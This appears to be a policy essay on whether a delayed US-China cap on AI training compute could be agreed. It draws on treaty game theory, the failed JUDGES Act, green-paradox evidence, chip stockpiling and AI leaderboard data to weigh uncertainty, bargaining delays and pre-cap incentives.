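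*International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty* (Helm 1998) applied the idea to transboundary acidification, the acid rain that one country's emissions cause in another. According to *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003), Helm's model has two countries that look identical until they learn their stakes. They cooperate while uncertain and stop once they know. Helm designed the model so that the countries would differ enough for cooperation to end, so it is a good illustration but weak evidence about how governments actually dealt with acid rain.

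### When nobody knows how much there is to gain

In the table, the total benefit of a cut is always 6 per unit, and the countries don't know how they will share it. Countries may also be unsure about the total, which Finus and Pintassilgo model by assuming that all countries will benefit equally, by an amount not yet known. The treaty then has three members whether countries join before or after learning the amount. In this case, learning it raises their payoffs, because they can make large cuts if pollution turns out to be very harmful and small ones if it doesn't.

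Kolstad found that uncertainty of this kind can reduce the number of countries in a treaty. In his model, each country either pollutes or stops. The harm a country suffers from one unit of pollution is a fraction of what stopping would cost it. If that fraction is 0.3, a treaty needs four members before stopping is worthwhile for the group, since 4 × 0.3 is more than 1 and 3 × 0.3 is less. Members of a treaty of exactly four stay because the treaty would collapse if any of them left. If the fraction is 0.11, the treaty needs ten members.

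Suppose the two fractions are equally likely. If countries find out which is true before they join, the treaty will have four members or ten, for an average of seven. If they never find out, they act on the average fraction, 0.205, and the treaty has five. If they join first and find out before deciding whether to pollute, it has only four. A treaty of ten would not last in this last case, because a country could leave without ending it. The other nine would still stop polluting if the harm turned out to be high, so the country that left would get most of the benefit while continuing to pollute.

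The larger treaty can survive if high harm is unlikely enough. With a 5 percent chance of high harm, a treaty of ten countries would hold even though they joined before learning how high the harm would be. A treaty of four would hold too. Kolstad therefore can't say that learning always makes treaties smaller.

Kolstad also tried giving each country its own uncertain level of harm, which is closer to Young's argument about not knowing who will gain. The treaty came out the same size as before. Kolstad points out that countries in the model can commit only once, before they learn anything, so this doesn't quite test Young's idea.

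Whether uncertainty helps also depends on how cautious governments are. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, extended a model of this kind to countries that dislike risk. In most of the cases studied, the outcome is best if nobody learns the damage when countries don't mind risk, but if countries learn it before joining when they dislike risk strongly. The paper suggests that this may be one reason a substantial climate agreement took so long.

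In the two-country example, risk aversion made the leader willing to accept a cap sooner, because the cap protected each country from ending up far behind the other. Risk aversion had the opposite effect in Ulph and colleagues' model, where the unknown damage hits every country equally, so a treaty can't protect one country from doing worse than the rest.

Governments' past behavior also gives some reason to doubt that shared uncertainty helps them agree. Kolstad cites a history of international health agreements by the economist Richard Cooper, who concluded that countries cooperated against communicable diseases only once they had largely settled what would work. President George W. Bush gave incomplete climate science as one reason for opposing the Kyoto Protocol, although the European Union faced the same uncertainty and wanted to act. Governments can also limit their exposure to uncertainty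 by signing for a shorter time. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds, in a random sample of agreements, that those made under greater uncertainty are more likely to have an expiry date.

A compute cap for 2033 involves both kinds of uncertainty, about who will be ahead and about how dangerous racing is. In the two-country example, the leader's willingness to sign an immediate cap depended on how dangerous it thought racing was, so an unsure leader could reasonably want to wait for evidence. But by the time the evidence arrived, it might also be clear who was ahead.

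### What rivals in an AI race know about each other

Uncertainty about a rival can also change how careful each side is when there is no treaty. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking more risk. The more safety the winner gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

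The simplest case has two teams that care only about winning safely. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level in the same range. The team with the higher ability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, each does best by choosing 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

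If both teams' abilities are public, the stronger team can set its safety level equal to its lead, because the weaker team can't overtake it even by giving up all safety. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent. Information makes a close race more dangerous, because a team with a lead of 0.1 can stay ahead only by accepting a 90 percent chance of disaster. But if the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, the stronger team can be safer than it would have been without the information.

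Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that danger generally increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their model has no treaty, so it describes what countries would face if they failed to agree, or while they waited for a cap to start. It suggests a difficulty with the waiting period, because inspectors have to count chips before a cap can take effect. Their counts could show both governments that the race is close and who is likely to be ahead when the cap begins.

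### Distant costs may simply feel smaller

People may accept a distant rule for a reason unrelated to who gains from it. Rogers and Bazerman (2008) argue in *Future lock-in* that people are often torn between what they think they should do and what they want to do, and are more likely to choose what they think they should do if it starts later. Their four experiments covered choices about donations, public policy and self-improvement.

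*Beware Commitment*, a blog post, quotes the researchers' description of one experiment on public policy. Participants read about programmes that they might think they should support but not want to, including a policy on petrol prices. Half learned that a programme would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and half that it would start as soon as possible. Those given the later start supported the programmes more.

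Charitable giving seems to work similarly. According to Conner's *Help People Do the Right Thing*, the economist Anna Breman found that a nonprofit's regular donors raised their gifts by more when it asked them to start the increase later.

Delay can make a policy easier to accept even without a veil of uncertainty. A driver may object less to a petrol price rise that is two years away, even though she knows she will still have to pay it. If governments react the same way, a country that is certain to be ahead in 2033 might still sign a cap because the sacrifice is far away. It might then regret signing as the date approaches, even if it has learned nothing new about its position.

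The effect may be less dependable than the experiments suggest. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) studied programmes that let employees commit now to start saving for retirement later. Earlier work, including Rogers and Bazerman's, mostly offered people only one option, either starting now or starting later. Reiff and colleagues argue that how an organisation offers the choice matters, and present evidence that offering a later start has more mixed effects than earlier research implied.

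A person who tells a researcher that she supports a petrol policy gives up nothing by saying so, whereas a government that signs a compute cap will be reminded by ministries, companies and the opposition of what it would lose. Delay may still make officials more willing to sign, because the loss would fall on their successors.

To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to reveal who gains from a rule without bringing its start much closer. Support would barely change if it came only from the rule being far off, but if it came from uncertainty, the side that learned it would lose should turn against the rule.

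### The JUDGES Act

The US Congress came close to testing this in 2024. The JUDGES Act would have created 66 new judgeships in federal trial courts, 63 permanent and three temporary, according to U.S. Courts. The president nominates federal judges, so each new post is valuable to whichever party holds the White House. The bill therefore would have staggered the posts over more than a decade, spanning three presidential administrations and six Congresses. According to ABC News' *House passes bill to add 66 new federal judgeships*, the bill's sponsors designed it this way so that lawmakers wouldn't knowingly give either party an advantage.

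The Democratic-led Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 1 August. The Republican-led House didn't vote until after Donald Trump won the election on 5 November. By then everyone knew he would fill the first batch of posts, which New India Abroad's *Biden vetoes bill to expand US judiciary* puts at 25. The White House threatened a veto on 10 December. Two days later, the House passed the bill by 236 votes to 173, and Courthouse News reports that only 29 Democrats voted for it. President Biden vetoed it on 23 December.

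In *Message to the Senate on the President's Veto of S. 4199*, Biden (2024) wrote that Congress hadn't fully examined how the work of magistrate judges and semi-retired "senior status" judges affected the need for new judgeships, or how to allocate them. He added that some of the judgeships would go to states where senators had been holding existing vacancies open, which he said suggested that heavy caseloads weren't the real motive for the bill. He didn't mention the election result among his reasons for the veto.

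These objections could all have been sincere, but most applied equally in August, when no senator blocked the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vetoes Legislation Creating 66 New Federal Judgeships* (2024) reports that Democratic leaders withdrew their support after Trump's victory. A spokesperson for Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, was fairly open about the reason, saying in ABA Journal's *Congress has passed a bill to add more US judges* that the sponsors designed the bill for a vote before the election and that the delay had completely changed the political environment.

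By December, unlike in August, both parties knew who would fill the first batch of posts. This probably explains the change better than timing does, since the first posts were only four months closer and the later ones were still years away.

The staggering also left it uncertain which party would fill most of the posts, since 41 of the 66 would come after the first batch. If each party had an even chance of filling any post whose president was unknown, then before the election each could expect to fill 33. After the election, Republicans could expect to fill about 45 and Democrats about 21. Most House Democrats found that unacceptable, even though their party might well have filled more than half of the later posts.

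The episode has other possible explanations. Unanimous consent doesn't require senators to record a vote, so some who disliked the bill may have kept quiet in August. The House and Senate have different members, and the president had his own view. Some Democrats may have been punishing Republicans for the delay as much as objecting to the judges. Republicans said the timing was more a matter of process than politics. Some Democrats still supported the bill. Chris Coons, who had worked on it for years, said he was disappointed by the veto and pointed to the short-staffed courts in his own state (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on JUDGES Act veto*, 2024).

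The House leadership also chose when to hold its vote, so the timing wasn't random. Whatever its reasons, waiting let it pass the bill if a Republican won and drop it if a Democrat did. The Senate had already consented, so it had no such option. When only one side can wait for the result, the uncertainty protects only that side.

The veto ended the bill in that Congress, and its House sponsor, Darrell Issa, introduced a new version in 2025. A different start date might have saved the original bill. If the first batch of judgeships had gone to the winner of the first presidential election after the bill became law, nobody would have known in December 2024 which party would fill them. A compute cap could start a fixed number of years after signing, rather than in January 2033, for the same reason.

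### From judges and pollution to two rival powers

The pollution model is more encouraging with two countries than with many, because if one leaves, there is no treaty left for it to free-ride on. Suppose that a unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to one country and 2 to the other. If they sign before learning which is which, each expects a payoff of 4.5 with the treaty and 3.25 without it. Once they know, the country that values cuts less would get 1.5 with the treaty and 2.5 without it, so it refuses unless the other pays it at least 1.

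A delayed cap depends on roughly that bargain, and the JUDGES Act suggests that real politicians respond to this kind of uncertainty. But a country in the pollution model doesn't mind if the other benefits more and can't improve its own chances while it waits, so the model leaves out much of the US-China rivalry.

The pollution models also assume that countries keep cooperating once they have joined and learned their stakes. In the two-country version, the country that turns out to have less to gain would be better off by 1 if it could quit. The JUDGES Act is little evidence that parties would keep cooperating, because it failed before anyone had to comply with it. If it had become law in August, Democrats would have needed a new law to take the posts away from Trump, but a country could escape a compute cap simply by starting a larger training run.

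The bill's failure is more informative about whether a cap would be adopted. Two presidents might announce a cap while neither knows which country will be ahead, but a treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate. If the Senate took several years to vote, senators could first see whether the cap would hold back American companies, much as the House could wait for the election.

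## How uncertain future positions in AI are

A delayed compute cap is easiest to accept when nobody can tell whom it will restrict. The leading AI companies are roughly in that position, since they overtake one another several times a year. This is much less true of the US and China, because American companies have built every leading model since 2023 and have far more chips for building the next ones.

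### Which company leads

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, ranks models with its Capabilities Index. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a poor long-term measure, because models tend to reach the top score within one to three years, by Epoch's estimate. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, so Epoch can compare models tested on different ones. The scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

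OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the top spot between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

Many of the 17 lead changes described in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* were between models from the same company. Between April and November 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro replaced one another. Going by Epoch's dates and scores, the lead passed from one company to another about eight times, or ten if the count includes 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-setting models. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the lead since March 2023, and OpenAI held it for roughly four fifths of that time.

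Some of the changes were also smaller than the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored one point higher on the index than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in, and its later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The margin of error around each score spans more than 11 points.

The top three have stayed close since then. In late October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. *AI #195* reports that within a month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was leading that index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Claude on Epoch's.

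Over the five or six years before a delayed cap starts, the set of leading AI companies could change. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had the top model three years later. So the company that a 2033 cap restricts most might not exist yet. That possibility adds useful uncertainty about future positions, but a pact between today's companies would not bind a newcomer, whereas a government rule would.

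### How far behind China is

All 17 of those leading models were American. Epoch finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last time the best American model scored no higher, give or take a point. The 14-month gap is how long it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

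The gap seems to have shrunk in the first half of 2026. Nearly all the top Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and since January the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's index. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a similar finding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models. AISI put two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of an Anthropic model released about four months earlier.

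By late November, the gap between Chinese and American models may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that it could reach nine. The US had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. American developers had also improved their defences against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already fallen quickly, from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

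These lags are all rough estimates. Open models trail closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's index, but about eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 probably has a narrower range of abilities than its American competitors.

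A short lag isn't much evidence that China is about to take the lead, either. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, though several of China's top labs deny that they owe their progress to this practice, known as distillation. To the extent that the accusation is true, the short lag may reflect copying, which can keep a company close behind its rivals but can't get it past them. Kimi K3's rise to the top of Arena's coding leaderboard in July, a first for a Chinese model, is better evidence that the lead could change.

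### Why the chips point the other way

The gap in hardware is much larger than the gap in test scores. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in April 2026 that the US had about ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of about seven months in what models can do. Epoch's estimates for four models help explain how both can be true:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
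|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

Epoch labels the first three compute figures speculative. If they are about right, DeepSeek matched Grok 4 nine months later with a fiftieth of the compute. A follower with few chips can stay close by being efficient and learning from what others have done.

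However, a compute cap restricts whoever wants to run the largest training runs, and that company or country may not have the best model. A cap of 10^26 FLOP in force throughout would have stopped Grok 4 but none of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have been trained even under a cap of 10^25. An American official who had no idea whose models would be best in 2033 could still guess that the cap would restrict her own country more, as long as she expected the US to keep most of the chips. Both countries might be able to exceed the cap easily by then, but the US would be leaving more of its capacity unused.

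Whether it will keep most of the chips is uncertain too, although the near term looks fairly clear. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT a top speed of 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 between 35 and 50 × 10^15. If the two companies count operations the same way, China would need roughly 20 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in the spring that China already had abundant compute for training a frontier model. But he wanted permission to sell chips there, and Transformer points out that he also said Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips because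 they were better.

None of this yields a reliable probability for 2033. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that haven't happened yet, gives a sense of how little the record settles. After *n* years without a change of leader, the chance of no change in the next *k* years is:

*(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)*

If we count the four years from 2023 to 2026 and assume a six-year delay, the US would have a 5/11 chance of keeping its lead throughout, and China would have a 55 percent chance of taking the lead at least once. If we start the count in 1960, on the view that the US has led in computing since about then, China's chance falls to 8 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on the starting year. The chip figures make a low chance more believable for the next few years, but they are weaker evidence about the years after that.

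### What the two sides believe

A government decides whether to sign a cap based on its own estimate of its chances, even if that estimate is wrong. After his summit with Xi in September 2026, President Trump said the US was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he gave this lead as his reason for not wanting to "open it up" to China. He also said "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way."

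That is well above the measured lags of four to nine months, although he may have been thinking of chips or unreleased models, which the indexes leave out. The promise to keep the lead matters more for a delayed cap. A president could believe that the US is a year ahead today and still admit that no one knows who will lead in 2033. But delaying a cap won't persuade a president who is sure the US will lead in 2033 to accept it, even if the true odds are close to even.

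Politicians have reasons to sound more certain than they are, so Trump may be less confident than his public remarks suggest. His AI adviser, David Sacks, estimated a far smaller lead in 2025, "maybe three to six months", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

Believing that the race is close doesn't necessarily make officials more open to a limit. When Kimi K3 came out, Sacks argued that the US couldn't risk slowing itself down with excessive regulation because it wasn't far ahead. Trump also opposes slowing down, but because he thinks the US is far ahead. The two-country example treated each government's chance of winning as fixed, whereas Sacks thought the US could improve its chance by trying harder.

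Another argument for refusing limits applies whatever the size of the lead. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the US accepts new limits, other countries will use them to catch up or overtake it. They expect authoritarian countries to cheat. Anyone who believes this will expect a 2033 cap to restrict only the US, even if China is ahead by then.

Chinese statements suggest that China is behind but gaining. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Stanford's annual AI Index had put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. A percentage difference in scores doesn't measure how long the follower needs to catch up. DeepSeek said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best, according to Transformer's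 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, complained in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money had never been one.

A newspaper and a company don't speak for the Chinese leadership, which may have a different estimate. But if Beijing expects the gap to keep closing while Washington expects to keep its lead, then, as described earlier, each expects to win and no start date for the limits suits them both.

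### If a lead makes itself bigger

Followers have usually caught up with a given American model in well under a year, in a race where people do much of the research. If AI systems took over that work, each of the leader's models would help to build the next one faster, and the leader might be much further ahead by the time followers matched a given model.

Suppose automating AI research makes progress ten times as fast, and the country that is behind automates its research seven months after the leader. In those seven months, the leader makes progress that would have taken 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old speed. When the follower speeds up too, it is still only seven months behind on the calendar, but the leader may find ways to use its much more advanced AI to stop the follower from catching up.

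This would change the date at which the uncertainty about the cap ends. If automated research arrived after two years in the earlier example and fixed the order for good, the leader's chance of being ahead would stay at 0.68. The leader would sign only if that chance were 0.57 or lower, so it would reject every later date. For two countries signing a cap in 2027 that takes effect in 2033, the uncertainty would then be about who will be ahead in 2029. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that, if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also might not. If they did arrive that soon, there would be hardly any uncertainty left to give the leader a reason to sign.

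There is only weak evidence that a lead in AI already helps the leader pull further ahead. The top scores on Epoch's index have risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, we would expect the line to steepen, although an index point has no natural size, so a straight line could hide some acceleration. Leads have not become longer either. China's lag did grow in late 2026, but chip rules and distillation can explain that.

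AI systems also still lack some of what a researcher needs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played a complicated board game and showed little sign of learning from experience. Learning from failed attempts is a large part of research. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) notes that critics doubt whether adding more AI software researchers would be enough for rapid progress. Experiments need chips, for example, and even a million AI researchers would have to wait for them. A chip shortage would slow such progress most in the country with fewer chips, so this objection should do little to reassure China.

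Even a runaway lead in software might not decide which country comes out ahead. In the same brief, Epoch's JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions of nanotechnology and other futuristic inventions often assume only that AI becomes more capable and don't seriously examine how hard the inventions are to build.

The Cairo Review places more of the danger in what each government believes about the race than in who is actually ahead. If Beijing or Washington thought the other was about to gain a permanent lead, it might consider attacking the other's data centers. A government that frightened would have a strong reason to want a limit on its rival, but it would want the limit to take effect immediately.

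## What parties do before the limit takes effect

If the US and China start negotiating a compute cap for 2033, both would have reasons from then on to hold out for better terms, train their largest models while they still can, or buy chips to strengthen a later claim. They can also use the years before the cap takes effect to get inspectors ready.

### A long-lasting deal is worth fighting over

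*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between countries into two stages. Countries first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, and then each has to resist the temptation to cheat. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the second stage and found that countries that care about the future are less likely to cheat, because the other side can punish them later. Fearon pointed out that caring about the future can also make the first stage harder. If a deal will last for decades, a slightly better version is worth a lot, so each side has more reason to hold out for it.

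His model has two possible deals. One gives the first country a benefit of *x* a year and the second country 1 − *x*. The other gives them *y* and 1 − *y*, with *x* larger than *y*, so they disagree about which to adopt. Each waits for the other to give in, and going without a deal costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is:

*(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))*

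Here *r* is the rate at which the parties discount the future. In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent a year, which gives an average wait of one year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average wait would be five years. Giving the deal a shorter life shortens the wait, because there is less to win by waiting.

This need not contradict the argument that a veil of uncertainty favours long-lasting rules, because the countries in Fearon's model know exactly which deal suits them. Suppose one version of a cap favours whoever is ahead in 2033 and the other favours whoever is behind. A country with a 60 percent chance of being ahead expects 0.6 from the first version and 0.4 from the second, a difference of 0.2, compared with 1 if it knew who would be ahead. With a 10 percent discount rate, this cuts the average wait for a deal from a year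 to about ten weeks. At even odds, the country expects the same from both versions and has no reason to hold out for either. But with a 60 percent chance and a 2 percent discount rate, the average wait rises back to 11 months.

So the veil of uncertainty matters more when the odds are close to even. Haggling becomes more important when each side can tell which terms suit it. However distant the cap was, the US and China could tell straight away whether some terms of a compute agreement suited them, such as which of their buildings inspectors could enter and which country had to open up first. They might also fight over how easy it should be to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become more powerful makes a concession by accepting terms that make it harder to leave.

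How the agreement sets the start date also affects how long the parties hold out for better terms. In Fearon's model, countries have a reason to settle because they go without the benefits of the deal while they bargain. If a cap starts in January 2033 no matter when they sign, signing in 2030 instead of 2027 doesn't delay those benefits (provided that inspectors can still be ready), so neither side has much reason to give way. If the cap starts six years after signing, each year of bargaining delays it by a year. Counting from the signing date therefore discourages holding out, as well as keeping it uncertain who will benefit.

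Quick talks may be a bad sign. In the model, countries have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect anyone to enforce, because they can accept terms that favor the other side and then ignore them. Two governments might agree within weeks on a strict compute cap for 2033 because neither expects to be held to it.

Fearon thinks his model helps explain the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the US shouldn't give up its bargaining power for little in return. He considered the arms race costly but expected the Soviets to back down first. An American official who is sure that China will run short of chips could reason the same way about a cap.

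The model probably overstates the delay in some negotiations. It allows only two deals, whereas a compute cap can be set at any number, and Fearon notes that countries able to keep making compromise offers may settle at once. In talks among many countries, a country that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. The US and China wouldn't face that pressure in talks with each other, since a cap on AI isn't much use without both of them.

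### Using the freedom while it lasts

Announcing a limit can increase the activity it is meant to reduce. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this effect in climate policy the green paradox. If governments plan to restrict oil use from 2050, oil still in the ground by then will be worth less, so its owners have a reason to sell more now. The extra supply lowers the price, and people burn more oil before the restriction begins.

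Norman and Schlenker (2024) tested this in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, using the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited US greenhouse gas emissions but never became law. While Congress considered the bill in 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether it would pass. On days when its chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery tended to fall, and it fell more for oil due later. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised the world's oil consumption at the time by 2 percent; their estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 2 to 4 percent.

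In 1990, the US Congress passed a limit on sulphur pollution that applied to the dirtiest coal plants from 1995. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, found that coal prices fell between those years, as Sinn's argument predicts, but the plants as a whole didn't burn significantly more coal or switch to dirtier coal. Only plants flexible enough to take advantage of the market increased their use. Most coal was sold under contracts lasting about ten years. In some states, regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plans in advance, and plants there bought cleaner coal before they had to.

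Investment may even fall before a limit takes effect. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) estimate in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* that climate policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019. They see this as evidence against the green paradox, although a company could sell its existing oil faster while spending less on looking for more. Much of the research on the paradox is theoretical, and Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf describe it in *Going Full Circle* as stylised analysis that doesn't try to assess how much the effects matter for policy.

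Before a training cap takes effect, parties can still do the training runs it will prohibit. They have no reserve of computing work to use up, because unlike oil, compute can't be saved for later. A chip that sits idle today can't do twice as much work tomorrow.

Landowners in North Carolina cut pines early to keep a legal restriction from applying to them. Under the Endangered Species Act, an owner whose pines attract the red-cockaded woodpecker can lose the right to cut them. The birds prefer old pines, so cutting early kept them away. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), found that the closer a plot was to known woodpecker colonies, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut.

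A developer facing a cap in January 2033 has a similar reason to bring forward a large training run planned for 2034. If the agreement restricts only training, the developer can keep using the finished model indefinitely. Developers could therefore attempt the largest training runs yet in the last months before the cap, with less time than usual for testing. Whoever had the most chips would gain the most from this rush and would keep the advantage after the cap began. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush by also restricting the use of models trained above the limit, but they would then be asking developers to switch off products that people were already paying for.

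### Stocking up on chips

Chinese companies have already bought chips ahead of American export rules. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800 processors due that year, and the rest for chips due in 2024. The US restricted sales of the A800 to China that October, so many of the 2024 chips probably never arrived.

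Huawei seems to have had more success stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough that they don't sit idle. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling it, and the US restricted its sale to China that December. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, later estimated that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks of this memory before the restriction. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

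These companies had only months of warning. Demand for AI chips was growing anyway, so not all of the buying was a response to the rules. The export rules also limited what companies could buy, while a training cap limits what owners can do with their chips. A cap makes chips less valuable for training after 2033, so a company that expects it to last has less reason to hoard them. The export rules are a better guide to how companies would respond if an agreement also limited chip production or ownership. They also suggest what a government would do if it signed a training cap but doubted that it would hold.

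### Raising a claim before the terms are fixed

Expecting a negotiation can change behaviour before there is anything to comply with. Julien Beccherle and Jean Tirole studied countries that know they will bargain over pollution limits later, in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2011). Each country already pollutes too much, because other countries suffer some of the harm. The coming talks give it another reason not to cut pollution, because a country that has already made cuts has less bargaining power when it asks others to pay for their own cuts or to go first.

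In *Climate Contracts* (2012), Bård Harstad found a related problem with investment. If a country develops technology that makes pollution cheap to reduce, the others can ask it to accept a tighter limit in the next agreement. Countries therefore invest too little when an agreement is short or about to expire. Similarly, a country might put off developing ways to work within a low compute cap, because showing that it can would encourage the other side to propose a lower one.

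The incentive to use more compute before the cap is strongest when negotiators base future limits on past use. Suppose two countries agree to divide a fixed total of training compute in proportion to what each used in the year before the cap. If each used 50 units, each gets half. If one raises its use to 100 while the other stays at 50, it gets two thirds. The other has the same incentive, and if both use 100, each still gets half, but they have doubled the compute they use for training before the cap. Limiting each country to half of its own past use has a similar effect, because every extra unit it uses before the cap raises its limit by half a unit.

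A baseline from before anyone had heard about the limit avoids this. Under the sulphur programme, plants received allowances based on the fuel they had used from 1985 to 1987. The government proposed the scheme in 1989, so a plant couldn't get a larger allowance by burning more coal in response. This may be one reason the rush that Sinn's argument predicts didn't happen, though Di Maria and colleagues attribute this to market conditions and other regulation.

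An old baseline is harder to use for AI compute, because there is no agreed record of how much each country used in, say, 2025. An old baseline also favours whoever was ahead at the time. Coffee exporters fought over this when they negotiated quotas in 1962. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) recounts that Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. They settled the dispute by limiting how long the agreement would last and planning to renegotiate. Brazil's share of the quotas fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 one.

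Koremenos argues that countries kept to the agreement because it was short. That also fits Fearon's model, since a bad quota matters less if it lasts only a few years. But countries are less uncertain about who will benefit from a short agreement, and the next negotiation is always close, so they have a reason to build up production to support their next claim.

A delayed cap set at one fixed number for every country removes most of the incentive to train more before it takes effect, because no country can raise its own limit that way. The incentive returns if negotiators set the number later, for example by defining the cap as the size of the largest model trained before 2033. A country that wanted a loose cap could then get one by training a very large model.

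### How much time inspectors need

The best argument for some delay is that nobody could properly enforce a cap that started tomorrow. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the US and China had to stop frontier training without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could otherwise be sure how the other was using its chips. With preparation, they could modify data centers so that the chips could serve customers but not train new models, which would be much less expensive than a shutdown.

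Preparations can begin before there is an agreement. The AI Futures Project suggests choosing and vetting auditors, working out what access they need, and developing equipment that monitors the traffic between chips. It also wants governments to act early to keep chips out of places where nobody can monitor them. Owners also need time to adapt. The sulphur law gave the dirtiest power plants about five years and the rest about ten. A company that knew a training cap was coming could design its next data centers for serving customers, which would cost less than converting them later.

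The published estimates mentioned earlier range from one year to "a few years". If preparation takes three years, it would justify only half of a six-year delay. The estimates assume that governments make a serious effort, and they cover only getting the technology ready. Getting permission to use it could take longer.

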